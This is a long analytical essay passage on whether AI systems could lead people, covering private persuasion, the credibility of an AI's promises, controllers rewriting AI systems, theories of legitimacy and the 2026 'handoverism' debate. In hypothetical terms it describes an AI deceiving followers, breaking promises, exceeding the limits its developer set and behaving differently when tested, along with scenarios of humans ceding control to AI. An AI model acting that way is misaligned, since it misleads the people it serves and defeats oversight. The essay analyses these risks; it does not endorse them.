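People who hear a public speech know that the rest of the audience heard it too, but private conversations don't create this common knowledge. Suppose an AI system is trying to organise a rent strike by 10,000 tenants of one landlord. A tenant who strikes alone will probably lose her home, but if most of them strike, the landlord will have to negotiate. The system talks to each tenant in private and convinces them all that the strike is justified. It can tell a tenant that 8,000 people have already joined, but she would expect a system that wanted a strike to tell everybody that, whether or not it was true. All 10,000 tenants could therefore support the strike and still pay their rent, because none of them can be confident that the others will join.

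Tailored messages can also contradict one another. Suppose the system tells half the tenants that the strike will last a week and the other half that it will go on until the landlord gives in. Any two tenants who compare their messages have about an even chance of finding the discrepancy. After ten random pairs have done so, the chance that nobody has found it is about one in a thousand. Human politicians also tell different audiences different things, but a doorstep chat usually leaves no record, while a tenant can forward a text conversation word for word.

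Tailored messages don't have to contradict each other. The system could honestly talk about repairs to a tenant with a leaking roof and about rent to one who is short of money. In some tasks followers need different instructions, as when an evacuation plan sends each district out by its own road. Tailoring becomes a problem when followers can't tell whether the messages sent to others are consistent with their own.

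An AI can publish one message for everybody, as a human leader can, but it would lose some persuasive power. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with an AI model to a fixed 200-word message written by the same model. The conversations were 41 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the fixed message had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

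An AI leader could recover much of the rest by publishing its plan and then answering questions in private, giving everyone the same facts. It would probably lose little persuasive power by not tailoring its arguments to each person. In the 2025 experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants, personalising the AI's arguments shifted opinion by only 0.43 points more. But *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the wider evidence as conflicting and cites a study in which GPT-4 persuaded people better than humans did when it had personal information about them.

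The AI's private conversations could still make people suspicious. A tenant who has read the public plan may wonder whether the AI has quietly told some of her neighbours to keep paying rent. Nobody would suspect a leader with only a loudspeaker of making 10,000 private deals. The AI could reduce the suspicion by publishing its answers with the names removed, or tenants could ask it the same question from several accounts and compare the replies.

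Unlike a speaker at a rally, a system that talks to everyone could also ask each tenant how many others would have to join a strike before she would, and call the strike only when enough of those conditions were met. If 6,000 tenants each said they would join a strike of at least 5,000, announcing the result publicly could give all 6,000 the assurance they had asked for. Union organisers can do this with pledge cards, but an AI could do it in an afternoon and revise the count as people changed their minds. The tenants would still have to believe the count and expect one another to believe it.

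## Trust: whether a machine's promises can be believed

A tenant who joins a rent strike takes a risk now for a benefit she may get months later. Suppose the AI system organising the strike promises to pay her legal costs if the landlord sues. She can't know whether it will keep this promise before she stops paying rent, so she has to trust that it is competent enough to have the money ready and that it has the good will to pay. She has to rely on its good will because the strike may be over by the time the bill arrives, and the system may no longer need her.

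Most large undertakings depend on people who act before they are rewarded. Soldiers fight before they get their land, and officials turn down bribes because they expect a pension. A rich leader could pay everyone in advance, but people still trying to gain power are rarely that rich, so they have to recruit with promises.

### Competence and good will

People may credit a machine with competence very easily. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a choice between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first box always held $1. An AI had supposedly predicted each person's choice, and the second box held $3 if the prediction was that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before people chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, 41 of 100 people took only the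 second box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined its contents. In a larger follow-up, the figures were about 43 and 15 per cent.

Participants in the follow-up estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent, although it wasn't predicting anything and the researchers had told them nothing about its accuracy. But predicting one choice is a narrow skill, and someone who thinks a machine can foresee her actions has no reason yet to think it will keep its promises.

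Good will is harder to demonstrate. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) points out that an ill-motivated head of government can say everything a well-motivated one would say. Voters who can't tell the two apart withhold powers they would gladly give the good one. To stand out, a good leader has to do something a bad one would lose too much by doing, and the paper suggests setting up independent commissions or appointing people from the other party. An AI system has the same problem, because a language model can write like a public-spirited leader regardless of what it later does.

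### Why a ruler gains from supporters who can depose him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why a ruler who answers to nobody has trouble gaining power. He imagines an island that yields a steady income to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler needs captains to fight them off. The captains bear the cost of a battle before it starts but are paid afterwards, for as long as their leader stays in power. Between battles the ruler has no use for them, so he is tempted to keep their pay for himself.

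If each captain deals with the ruler alone and never hears from the others, a ruler who cheats one captain loses only that captain's support. If the captains meet at a court, a ruler who cheats one of them loses the support of them all when the next challenger arrives, but he can keep the island's whole income until then. Myerson calls this a weak court, as opposed to a strong court, which can also remove him at once.

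Myerson gives a numerical example. Taking a year as the unit of time, the island yields 90 a year, and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Against rivals who behave in the same way, the leader does best with 30 captains, each paid 2.5 a year. By Myerson's formulas, a leader who keeps paying them can expect a future worth 100. If he stops paying and keeps everything until the next challenger arrives, he can expect 360. A weak court therefore can't hold him to his promise, and the captains can work this out beforehand, so none of them will fight for him. A strong court can depose him, which makes cheating worth nothing to him. He therefore pays, the captains fight, and he is better off for having created the court.

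Tyrants who terrorised their own courtiers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, are a problem for this argument. Myerson replies that their early supporters must have misjudged them. That reply could explain away almost any counterexample, but he also notes that the Soviet party elite gained secure privileges after Stalin's death, as the model predicts.

An AI leader that talks to each follower separately and in private is in the same position as Myerson's weakest ruler, whose captains communicate only with him. If the AI refuses to pay one tenant's legal costs, she can't warn the others unless she can reach them some other way. An AI leader should therefore let its followers talk to one another through a channel it doesn't run, so that they have reason to believe its promises.

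### How large a promise can be

The theory of repeated games gives a simple condition for when a promise will hold. Let *v* be the value to the leader, in each period, of having her followers' trust. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she puts on the next period compared with this one. If breaking a promise ends the trust for good, she loses *vd* + *vd*² + *vd*³ and so on, and the promise holds if what she would gain by breaking it is at most:

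*v* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

If *v* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, the limit is 90. The leader will keep a promise if breaking it would gain her 80, but not if it would gain her 100. Suppose the leader is an AI system, and in each period there is a 20 per cent chance that its controller replaces it with a new version that doesn't inherit its stake in the followers' trust. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being there to benefit next period, so *d* falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the limit to about 26.

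| Chance of replacement each period | *d* | Largest temptation the promise survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 90 |
| 1% | 0.891 | 82 |
| 5% | 0.855 | 59 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 26 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 8 |

The same calculation applies to human rulers. At the 5 per cent discount rate in Myerson's example, an income of 1 a year is worth 20 if it lasts forever, but only 4 if it stops when the next challenger arrives.

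Replacement does much less damage if the outgoing version cares about its successor's standing as much as its own. A party leader close to retirement may keep a difficult promise for the sake of the party. A developer could try to give an AI system the same concern for later versions. If that worked, it would bring *d* back to 0.9, but followers would need some evidence that it had.

Under this condition, a leader's promises are also more believable if her followers act together. If she has 1,000 followers and only the one she cheats stops trusting her, she loses a thousandth of *v*, and the limit falls from 90 to 0.09. Secrecy also makes promises less believable. If followers discover only half of all broken promises, the limit is 45.

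### Believing a leader about the facts

Followers also need to believe what a leader tells them about the present. A leader who gains whenever people work hard has a reason to call every project promising. In Hermalin's 1998 model, only the leader knows how good the project is. According to *Leading the Ignorant*, a later paper, she convinces her followers by visibly working harder when the project is good.

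A leader can convince followers that a project is good by working hard on it herself, but only if she gives something up to do so. Suppose her followers' work is worth 30 to her on a good project and 10 on a bad one, and she would need to gain at least 15 to make up for a night's lost sleep. She would work through the night only for the good project, so followers who see her do it can conclude that the project is good. A machine that gives up nothing by running all night would do it for either project, so followers would learn nothing from its example. But if the machine has a fixed amount of computing time and other uses for it, followers who see it spend that time on the project can draw the same conclusion as they would from a human leader's lost sleep.

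Some leaders inspire people without giving them the facts. *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?* (Hermalin, 2023) models a leader who knows how much the group's work will achieve. Some of her followers respond to emotional appeals, and the rest are fully rational. She gives them the facts when those are good enough to motivate people, and otherwise makes a stirring speech that leaves them out.

A rational follower who hears the speech therefore knows that the news is poor. But he also knows that a very charismatic leader makes speeches in a wider range of situations, so her speech is weaker evidence of bad news. Suppose the return to work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a mildly charismatic leader makes speeches when the return is below 0.4, the follower who hears one expects a return of about 0.2. If a more charismatic leader makes them whenever it is below 0.8, he expects about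 0.4, and works harder for her even though the speech itself doesn't move him. Hermalin jokes that charisma is the ability to get away with hiding bad news. A charismatic leader may also be tempted not to find out the facts.

This model doesn't require the leader to feel anything. A machine could have charisma in Hermalin's sense if enough people responded to its appeals, and people immune to those appeals would then have a reason to work harder too. But charisma wouldn't make the machine's promises any safer to believe, since it helps a leader conceal things from followers and adds no penalty for cheating them.

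### How leaders keep their credibility

Experiments suggest that people watch what leaders do as well as what they say. *Raising the price of talk* (Houser, Levy and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which players decided how much to contribute to a common fund, and a leader could suggest an amount without being bound by it. The suggestions increased cooperation in every version of the experiment. When the other players could easily see what the leader contributed, both the leader and the group were more likely to follow the suggestion, and the group earned more.

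*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) studied how leaders stay believable when they have a reason to mislead. Each group had five investors and an advisor. An investor could keep 7 tokens, or invest and receive one token for each person who invested, plus 0 to 5 more depending on the investment's quality. The advisor saw an estimate of the quality that was right 80 per cent of the time, and told the group whether to invest. At a quality of 1, full investment paid the advisor well but left each investor with 6 tokens, one fewer than they could have kept.

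Only 14 per cent of advisors consistently recommended investing at every estimate above 0, the rule that would have suited them best in a single round. When an advisor recommended investing and the quality turned out to be 0 or 1, fewer people followed that advisor's next two recommendations to invest. Advisors who held back at estimates of both 0 and 1 tended to earn the most.

The advisors then moved to new groups, which saw a summary of how each advisor had done. When an advisor with no record of bad advice recommended investing, an average of 4.1 of the five investors did so, compared with 2.9 when the advisor had given bad advice at least twice.

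In one version, the investors saw the same estimate as the advisor, so the advice gave them no new information about the investment. They followed it just as readily, and about four in five invested when the advisor recommended it. The advice helped each investor guess what the others would do, and a machine could help a group in the same way.

Cooper and colleagues also tested automated advisors, which recommended investing at any estimate above 0. Investors knew that the advisor followed a fixed rule but not what the rule was. They followed its advice 67 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for human advisors. The experiment can't show whether this gap reflects distrust of machines or the fact that the automated rule was less cautious than most of the human advisors.

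### What a machine has to lose

Prison and disgrace give human leaders reasons to keep their word. Nobody can lock up a machine, but followers can punish any leader that needs them by withdrawing their support, as Myerson's captains do to their ruler. A machine trying to build a hundred hospitals will need builders and donors next year, so it has something to lose by cheating them this year. The promise condition requires only that this loss affects its decisions, whether or not it feels anything.

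The followers would have to know this about the machine. From long experience, people can assume that most human leaders want to stay in office. A machine's aims depend on how its developers trained it and what its controller tells it, and outsiders can only guess how much weight it gives to the future. If its only aim is to finish its current task, *d* is close to zero and even a small temptation is enough for it to break a promise. It may also stop needing followers at some point, as when the last hospital opens. This happens to human leaders too. In the model behind Cooper and colleagues' experiment, the threat of losing followers can't restrain an advisor in the final round.

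A machine may have less to gain from cheating. Myerson's ruler wants the island's income for himself, while a machine has no use for personal wealth and no relatives to enrich. This would be an advantage over many human rulers, but a machine with no private interests could still have a reason to break its promises. If it cares only about hospitals, it could pay for another ward with the pensions it promised to the builders. Human idealists have broken promises for similar reasons.

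Some promises don't depend on motives. A short program could hold the strike fund and pay out whenever the landlord sues a member. The tenants would need someone they trusted to read the program, and an assurance that nobody could change it. But a fixed rule covers only what its programmers foresaw. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2013), in *Leadership, coordination, and corporate culture*, found a similar trade-off in a model of human leaders. A leader learns more about the best course over time, so followers may doubt that she will stick to the one she announced. A resolute leader removes that doubt but learns less from her followers.

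An AI system that could lead people would be far harder to inspect than a short program, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would a contract. Inspection may also help less than expected. When Cooper and colleagues showed investors, after each round, the estimate the advisor had seen, earnings didn't improve significantly, but raising the accuracy of the estimates from 80 to 90 per cent did improve them. Houser and colleagues found a clearer benefit from openness, but they showed people what the leader had done with her own money.

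A machine could instead rely on a long public record of kept promises. Such a record is good evidence only of how the machine handles temptations no larger than those it has already faced. An agent that breaks promises only when it would gain more than 90 units will keep every promise it could gain 50 by breaking. Observers who have seen it keep a thousand such promises still can't tell whether it would break one to gain 200.

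A system's record of keeping promises is more informative when the system runs as identical copies. If 1,000 copies each run a district, a broken promise in one district is evidence about all of them, whereas one corrupt human deputy proves little about his colleagues. The system could therefore lose everyone's trust through a single breach, which gives it more reason to keep its word everywhere. Testers can also learn about every copy by examining one, provided that the copy can't tell a test from real use.

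### When someone else can rewrite the promiser

These replies assume that the agent that makes a promise will also decide whether to keep it. Suppose the landlord buys the firm that runs the tenants' AI system and instructs the system not to pay legal costs. The system may have meant what it said, and it may have kept every earlier promise, but the tenants won't get their money. They may not even notice the change until the bills go unpaid, because the system has the same name and writing style.

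A machine's promise therefore has to satisfy the condition for both the machine and its controller. Suppose the machine's limit is 90 and it would gain only 20 by breaking the promise. The controller values the followers' trust at 5 per period, which gives it a limit of 45 at the same *d*. It would gain 200 by breaking the promise, so it will break it. Followers who understand this will consider the controller's interests more than the machine's character.

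Human subordinates share part of this problem. A general can promise a town safe passage and then receive orders to attack it. But his government can't change what he wants, and he can resign or protest in public. If it dismisses him, the town can see that he is gone.

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) draws on a theory by the economist Eric Van den Steen that people doubt a strategy if the person announcing it doesn't control the decisions it depends on. An AI leader has this problem if its controller can overrule it. Gans presents his own model as a thought experiment. In it, an AI with more credibility needs less formal control, because people already agree with it. That helps when followers only need to accept the AI's judgement, but a new owner could still cancel a plan to pay the tenants' costs, even if followers agreed with it.

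The controller's power can also protect followers from a machine that wouldn't keep its commitments. Suppose a firm tests a new model before releasing it and finds that the model often exceeds the limits the firm set. Staying within agreed limits is among the simplest commitments an agent can make, so people would have little reason to trust this model to keep harder ones, however capable it was. They would be safer if the firm could withhold the model or change it.

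Dividing that power is one way to keep it without letting the controller cancel promises at will. *Accessing the State*, a study of dictatorships, argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite enough access to the state to threaten him. By the same reasoning, a firm's announcement that it won't interfere with its AI system gives little assurance if nobody can stop it from doing so. Altering the system could require two digital keys, one of them held by the tenants' association. The landlord then couldn't cancel the payments even by buying the firm, but the firm would also need the association's agreement to make urgent repairs.

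## Legitimacy: whether a machine could be entitled to lead

A machine could keep every promise it made and still have no right to lead anyone. If a kidnapper has always released his hostages after being paid, a family has good reason to believe him and do as he says, but he has no right to give them orders.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a leader is entitled to direct them, while justified legitimacy is the leader's actual entitlement, whatever people believe. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) makes the same distinction between a descriptive and a prescriptive sense of the word. His example of the prescriptive sense is the biblical instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's, which presupposes that Caesar is not a robber.

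People can be wrong about whether a leader is entitled to lead. Subjects have sincerely believed that terrible kings ruled by divine right, and a fairly elected mayor may govern a town that is sure someone rigged the count. Perceived legitimacy gets a leader obedience without constant force or payment, but it doesn't settle whether people ought to obey.

### Tradition, charisma and law

Max Weber thought people see a ruler as entitled to lead for three reasons: long custom, devotion to an extraordinary individual, or appointment under valid rules. Most real governments rely on more than one of these.

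A machine would take longest to acquire the legitimacy that comes from custom, though perhaps only a generation. If a city put an AI system in charge of its water in 2030, by 2055 nobody under 25 would remember any other arrangement. Developers replace their models far more often than that, so people would have to become accustomed to the office rather than to a particular model, as they do when one king succeeds another. An update that suddenly changed the system's policies would remind everyone how new the arrangement was.

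Charisma can come much faster. Weber defined it as the extraordinary powers that followers believe a leader has, and a machine that stopped an epidemic might have it within weeks. But he thought charismatic leaders must keep proving themselves, because followers leave when a leader stops succeeding. A machine could also lose its charisma if followers learned that a firm had trained it to sound inspiring, or that anyone with a copy could set up an identical leader.

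Legal authority suits a machine best, because people owe obedience to the rules, and to the office-holder only within them. Weber's ideal official also works without anger or favouritism. A legislature can grant this authority quickly, and Albania has already given an AI system the title of minister. Higher offices would be harder for a machine to hold. The American constitution, for example, requires a president to be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35. People would stop believing in the machine's legal title if a court struck down the law that granted it, or if they came to think the firm behind the machine had bought that law.

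The quickest realistic route probably combines all three. A legislature appoints the machine to a dull job, the machine does it visibly well, and after some years people stop finding the arrangement strange.

### When following an authority is justified

Joseph Raz's "service conception", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and later refined, is among the most influential accounts of legitimate authority. On this view, an authority is legitimate over a person if that person would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgment, and if the matter is not one where deciding for themselves is more important than deciding correctly.

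The "reasons that already apply" are the follower's, not the leader's. For example, a sick man has a reason to take the right dose before any doctor speaks to him, and the doctor's authority comes from helping him act on it.

Raz's account also explains why someone might follow an order he disagrees with. Suppose a resident picks the safer road out of a flooded city 60 per cent of the time, and a machine picks it 90 per cent of the time. If he takes the machine's advice only when he agrees with it, he takes the road he would have chosen anyway and is still right 60 per cent of the time. He gains from the machine only by letting its decision replace his own. He should still ignore it if he has just watched the bridge on its route collapse. The machine may have authority over him but not over a hydrologist who picks the safer road 95 per cent of the time, because she has no reason to defer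 to it.

A machine meets these conditions most easily in a pure coordination problem. For example, 500 rescue teams responding to an earthquake might need to agree on one of twelve equally clear radio channels. If they choose at random, any two teams have a one-in-twelve chance of picking the same channel, but if every team uses the channel the machine names, they can all talk. Each team already had a reason to use the same channel as the others, and none has a stake in being the one to choose it.

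This works only if the other teams follow the machine. If the mayor names a different channel and seven teams in ten follow her, a team does better on the mayor's channel. In coordination problems, justified legitimacy therefore depends partly on perceived legitimacy, and Raz held that a political authority normally needs effective power to be legitimate. The entitlement is also thin, because a published roll of a twelve-sided die would have had the same entitlement if everybody had followed it.

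A dispute over values is much harder for a machine to settle. A town might be able to protect 3,000 homes by building a flood barrier through the cemetery where its families have buried their dead for three centuries. If the machine forecasts floods well, the town should use its forecasts. But someone also has to weigh the graves against the homes, and the residents disagree about how much each matters. They can't check the machine's judgment on that question the way they can check its flood forecasts. Many would also say that a town should decide for itself what it owes its dead, even if it decides badly.

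The town can still do only one thing, so the residents have a reason to accept some common decision. A council vote could supply that decision as well as a machine could. Raz's test compares following an authority with judging alone, whereas in politics the usual alternative to one leader is another leader. If both the machine and the council pass the test, it doesn't determine which is entitled to decide. On a question of values, the council has the better claim because the residents chose it.

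The philosopher Stephen Darwall has objected that Raz's conditions don't establish a right to obedience. A man might save more for retirement by following all of a financial expert's instructions, but he doesn't wrong her by ignoring them. If Darwall is right, Raz's account shows only when people would be wise to follow a machine. A government that wanted to fine residents for leaving by the wrong road would need further justification. Most objections to rule by machine concern coercive decisions like this.

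### Rule that citizens cannot understand

Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, asks whether government by algorithm can be legitimate, setting aside the familiar worries about privacy. He models his argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Supporters of epistocracy argue that political questions have better and worse answers, and that the people who are better at finding the right ones should rule. Estlund replied that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to rule, because a ruler needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

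Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the wise. His argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Public decisions that coerce people are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how they are made.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher considers two responses, resistance, which means keeping algorithms out of public decisions, and accommodation, which means finding ways for people to keep up with them, such as enhancing human abilities. He expects neither to succeed without risking other things people value in public decision-making, including the better decisions algorithms may offer.

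The demand for understanding is difficult to apply consistently. Few citizens could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and most people don't conclude that the bank is illegitimate. A defender of Danaher can answer that some economists outside the bank understand its decisions and would say so if its reasoning made no sense. Nobody could do this with a sufficiently opaque machine. The demand therefore seems more reasonable if it requires that some independent people understand the decisions and that any citizen could learn to.

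The second step is an empirical claim that needn't hold for every system. If a government used something like the Habermas Machine to collect a million people's views before each decision, those people might have a larger part in governing than they do now. They would also need some assurance that their views affected the result.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate but denies that it does so by itself. On this view, opacity matters because it leads rulers to violate their duties to the public and the public's rights. A secret trial is wrong, for instance, because a court owes the defendant a chance to answer the case against him. The paper argues that algorithmic decision-makers seem not to be subject to these duties, so the standards for judging human governments may not apply to them.

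That argument is weaker support for a machine's right to lead than it appears. A ministry that uses an algorithm still owes citizens whatever it owed them before. If a machine ruled without a ministry, owing its subjects nothing would be a poor reason to think it entitled to rule them.

### Reasons that the public can inspect

Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, make a narrower objection. It concerns officials and judges, who apply laws that someone else has made, and it runs as follows:

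1. Their decisions are democratically legitimate only if they serve the lawmakers' ends, rest on reasons that fit those ends, and rest on reasons that the public can inspect.
2. A machine-learning system reaches its decisions by statistical operations that are opaque in several ways.
3. Decisions that such a system determines therefore fall short, even if they are efficient and accurate.

Suppose a parliament grants a benefit to people too ill to work. Officials judge 90 per cent of claims correctly and a model judges 95 per cent correctly, partly because it uses the fact that claimants from certain streets are usually turned down. A woman from one of those streets loses her benefit. She has a complaint that the model's higher accuracy doesn't resolve, because parliament never made her address a reason for refusing her and she has no way to discover that it counted against her.

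Since 2022, language models have become able to give fluent reasons for almost any decision, but those may not be the reasons that produced it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) similarly argues in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that when a chatbot cites a source, a reader can check whether the source supports the answer but has no reason to believe that the answer came from it.

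Human officials also invent reasons after the fact. Courts deal with this by judging whether the stated reasons are good enough to support the decision, whatever the official was really thinking, and overturning it if they aren't. A legislature could apply the same test to a machine, letting its decisions stand only if a human tribunal accepted its published reasons. Beckman and colleagues leave room for such arrangements, since they think much depends on whether the surrounding institutions secure reasons that people can inspect.

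A tribunal can review the decisions of a machine that applies the law because the law determines which reasons count. If the machine chose a country's goals, the tribunal would have no lawmakers' goals to compare the machine's reasons with, and it would be judging the machine's choice of goals.

### Equality, removal and accountability

A more sweeping objection comes from the democratic ideal that nobody is born to rule or to be ruled. One way to put it is:

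1. The members of a political community are equals, and anyone who rules them must do so on terms that respect this.
2. Those terms require the ruler to be one of them, living under the same laws, and require that they can remove the ruler.
3. A machine isn't one of them, and they may be unable to remove it.
4. A machine therefore isn't entitled to rule them.

An elected president pays the taxes she raises, can go to prison under the laws she signs, and becomes an ordinary citizen when her term ends. None of this would be true of a machine, which is one objection to letting it lead. The strength of the objection depends on why rulers should live under their own laws. If the purpose is to keep them honest, a different safeguard could achieve that for a machine, but no safeguard could replace the requirement if its purpose is to express that rulers are no better than the people they rule.

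Equality might even count slightly in a machine's favour. In the philosopher Niko Kolodny's account, people can object to being placed beneath another person. A machine has no rank in human society, so citizens who all obeyed it could remain one another's equals. But if a single firm could instruct the machine, the firm's owners would rank above everyone else.

A constitution could give a machine a fixed term and let voters dismiss it, but keeping dismissal practical would be harder. After a machine has run the hospitals, tax offices and power grid for twenty years, voters may still have the right to dismiss it but have nobody left who can do its work. They would know this, and so would anyone who profited from keeping the machine in place. A country could guard against this dependence by training human staff and handing the work back to them for, say, two weeks every year, which would also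 show how much the machine was contributing.

Bryson puts accountability ahead of any particular way of using AI. Asked how to tell whether a president who uses an AI assistant is still in control, she answered that the question arises at every level of power, and that people whose decisions carry more weight have more need of a network around them that can hold them to account. She added that there is no simple way to monitor for good use. Her answer was about human presidents, but her reasoning applies at least as strongly to a machine.

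To hold a leader to account, people have to find out what the leader did, demand an explanation, and penalize the leader if the explanation is bad. A machine could make the first step easier by logging every decision, but its explanations may not reflect how it actually decided. Penalizing it is the hardest part. In a 2024 post, Bryson compared AI to a library or, if anyone were foolish enough to give it legal personality, to a city or corporation, which people have governed for thousands of years. But a corporation has human directors, whom a court can fine or imprison.

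The law could make a machine's controller answer for the machine's decisions as directors do. The controller would then have strong reason to watch those decisions closely and overrule any that might lead to legal action. Under the attribution test, a controller that would overrule any decision it disliked is the real leader. Holding a human responsible for everything a machine does therefore tends to reduce the machine to an instrument. The machine could keep real discretion only if the controller answered for something narrower, such as testing it properly and reporting its faults.

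### The case for handing over by consent

In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly over whether humanity should voluntarily give AI systems power. Several essays had already attacked "AI successionism", which the journalist Sigal Samuel defined in Vox as the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over even if people go extinct. Torres (2026) quotes this definition in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* but considers the label too narrow, because many people who reject AI heirs still want transformed, machine-merged descendants to replace today's humans.

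*Against Against Handover*, which Scott Alexander published in October on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, replies to critics of successionism. He complained that some critics confused successionism with what he calls handoverism, though he conceded that the three essays he linked to distinguish the two. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. An AI is aligned if its aims match those of the people it is meant to serve.

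*AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) lists the five versions that Alexander describes, from weakest to strongest: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The weakest starts from the fact that a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, who can refuse to help him. AI may replace both. If AI soldiers obey the president, he can stage a coup whenever he likes, and if they obey a committee, its members can stage one together. Alexander concludes that the AI soldiers would have to be loyal to democracy itself. He already regards this as a kind of handover, because the government would ultimately depend on machines with democratic values.

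His thought experiment about the presidency goes further. After a constitutional amendment, the candidates in 2028 are four well-known American politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10. The machine is cleverer than its rivals, can't lie, wants only to serve, consults wiser people where it is weak, and is closer to the voter's own opinions than any other candidate. Alexander asks whether the voter would really choose one of the others. His argument has roughly this form:

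1. The state exists to provide people with services such as order, coordination and redistribution.
2. People may automate a service if a machine provides it better.
3. Claude 10 would govern better by every standard that the voter cares about.
4. The voter therefore has no good reason to reject it for being a machine.

This is persuasive as a claim about one voter's choice, and the scenario answers several of the objections above. Claude 10 would hold office by law, for a limited term, after winning an election. Voters who opposed it would have no more cause for complaint than if a human had won.

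The opening premise, that governing is only a service, is the easiest to dispute. People who think a town should decide for itself what to do with its cemetery value making the decision as well as getting a good result, so they would lose something if someone else made it, as they would not if someone else collected the rubbish. Alexander's third version, the "Parliament of Angels", is more likely to satisfy them. Each citizen trains an AI on their own political views, the AIs negotiate and vote on the citizens' behalf, and any citizen can step in and vote directly.

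The thought experiment also assumes that Claude 10 is aligned, which real voters would have to judge from outside. And it leaves out who controls the machine. If Anthropic, which makes Claude, could retrain the president in office, voters would in effect have elected Anthropic. If nobody could change or dismiss the machine, a flaw that appeared in its second month would affect its decisions until the next election. It would probably be best if Congress could remove the machine, as it can a human president, but nobody could retrain it during its term.

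Re-election would be a weaker check on a machine president than on a human one. AI systems have already out-argued champion debaters in text conversations, and a president who had that ability and could talk to every voter directly might never lose. Alexander himself fears elections in which human candidates use AI-made propaganda. Voters would also need some protection from the machine candidate's persuasion, even if everything it told them was true.

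The strongest version of Alexander's view has no elections. In a passage quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he says he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish this, and that she can't see where the consent of most of humanity would come in. A generation that hands over permanently also decides for everyone born afterwards, who never had a vote, whereas one that elects Claude 10 can change its mind four years later.

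Teslo treats handoverism as a common view among people who build AI. Parekh reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the large AI firms holds some version of it. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published the essay, so the figure is an impression rather than a survey result.

Industry leaders have mostly rejected the idea in public. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, as saying people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". The news site Axios then reported that some Anthropic employees thought humans should and would hand over authority, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic disputed this account of its views.

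Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with an argument from legitimacy, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but holds that even if it is true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same reasoning applies "word for word" to government by AI. His argument applies well to Alexander's godlike AI, which nobody could vote out, but less well to an elected machine with a fixed term, because the main objection to autocrats is that they rule people who never chose them and can't remove them.

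Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Being Against Handoverism* that critics of a handover have no better plan. As far as he can tell, their proposals are either worse or would soon collapse, and the only clear alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* also raises the choice of whether to build it, but argues that any legitimate process for such a transformative technology would begin with that decision.

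A handover could also happen without anyone's consent. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that OpenAI published as its author's own view, describes a company whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people can. Its human managers only slow it down, so competition pushes them to give up control, and the same happens at other companies until people no longer direct the economy. Governments under similar pressure might give up control of the state. A referendum held at that stage would ask voters to choose between approving the machines' rule and shutting down the systems that feed them, so a yes vote would be weak evidence of consent.

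## The argument that a leader must be human

People might accept that a machine was competent, honest and lawfully appointed, and still be unable to follow it as they follow a person. Two bodies of psychological research on leadership give some reason to expect this. Put as strongly as possible, the argument is:

1. Large numbers of people follow a leader only if they see the leader as one of them.
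2. They see a leader as one of them because the leader has the same nature and the same kind of body, runs the same risks and will share their fate.
3. No machine has these things in common with people.
4. No machine can therefore lead people on a large scale.

This argument has a gap, because it infers how followers see machines from what machines are. If people mistook a machine for a human, or counted it as one of them for some other reason, it might still lead them. A defender could reply that nobody can keep up such a pretence in front of millions, and claim only that people won't follow a machine they know to be a machine. This narrower claim would still be important, since people would normally know if a public official were a machine.

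### How following evolved

Van Vugt, Hogan and Kaiser (2008), in *Leadership, Followership, and Evolution*, ask why anyone follows, given that leaders usually gain more than followers and natural selection rewards relative success. They imagine two thirsty people, Pat and Jamie, who must travel together for protection. If both go to Pat's preferred waterhole, Pat gains 3 units of reproductive success and Jamie gains 1. If both go to Jamie's, the gains are reversed. If they split up, neither gains anything. When people play this game and choose at the same time, most pairs fail because each tries to lead. But if Pat sets off first, Jamie gains 1 by following and nothing by going elsewhere, so Jamie does better to follow.

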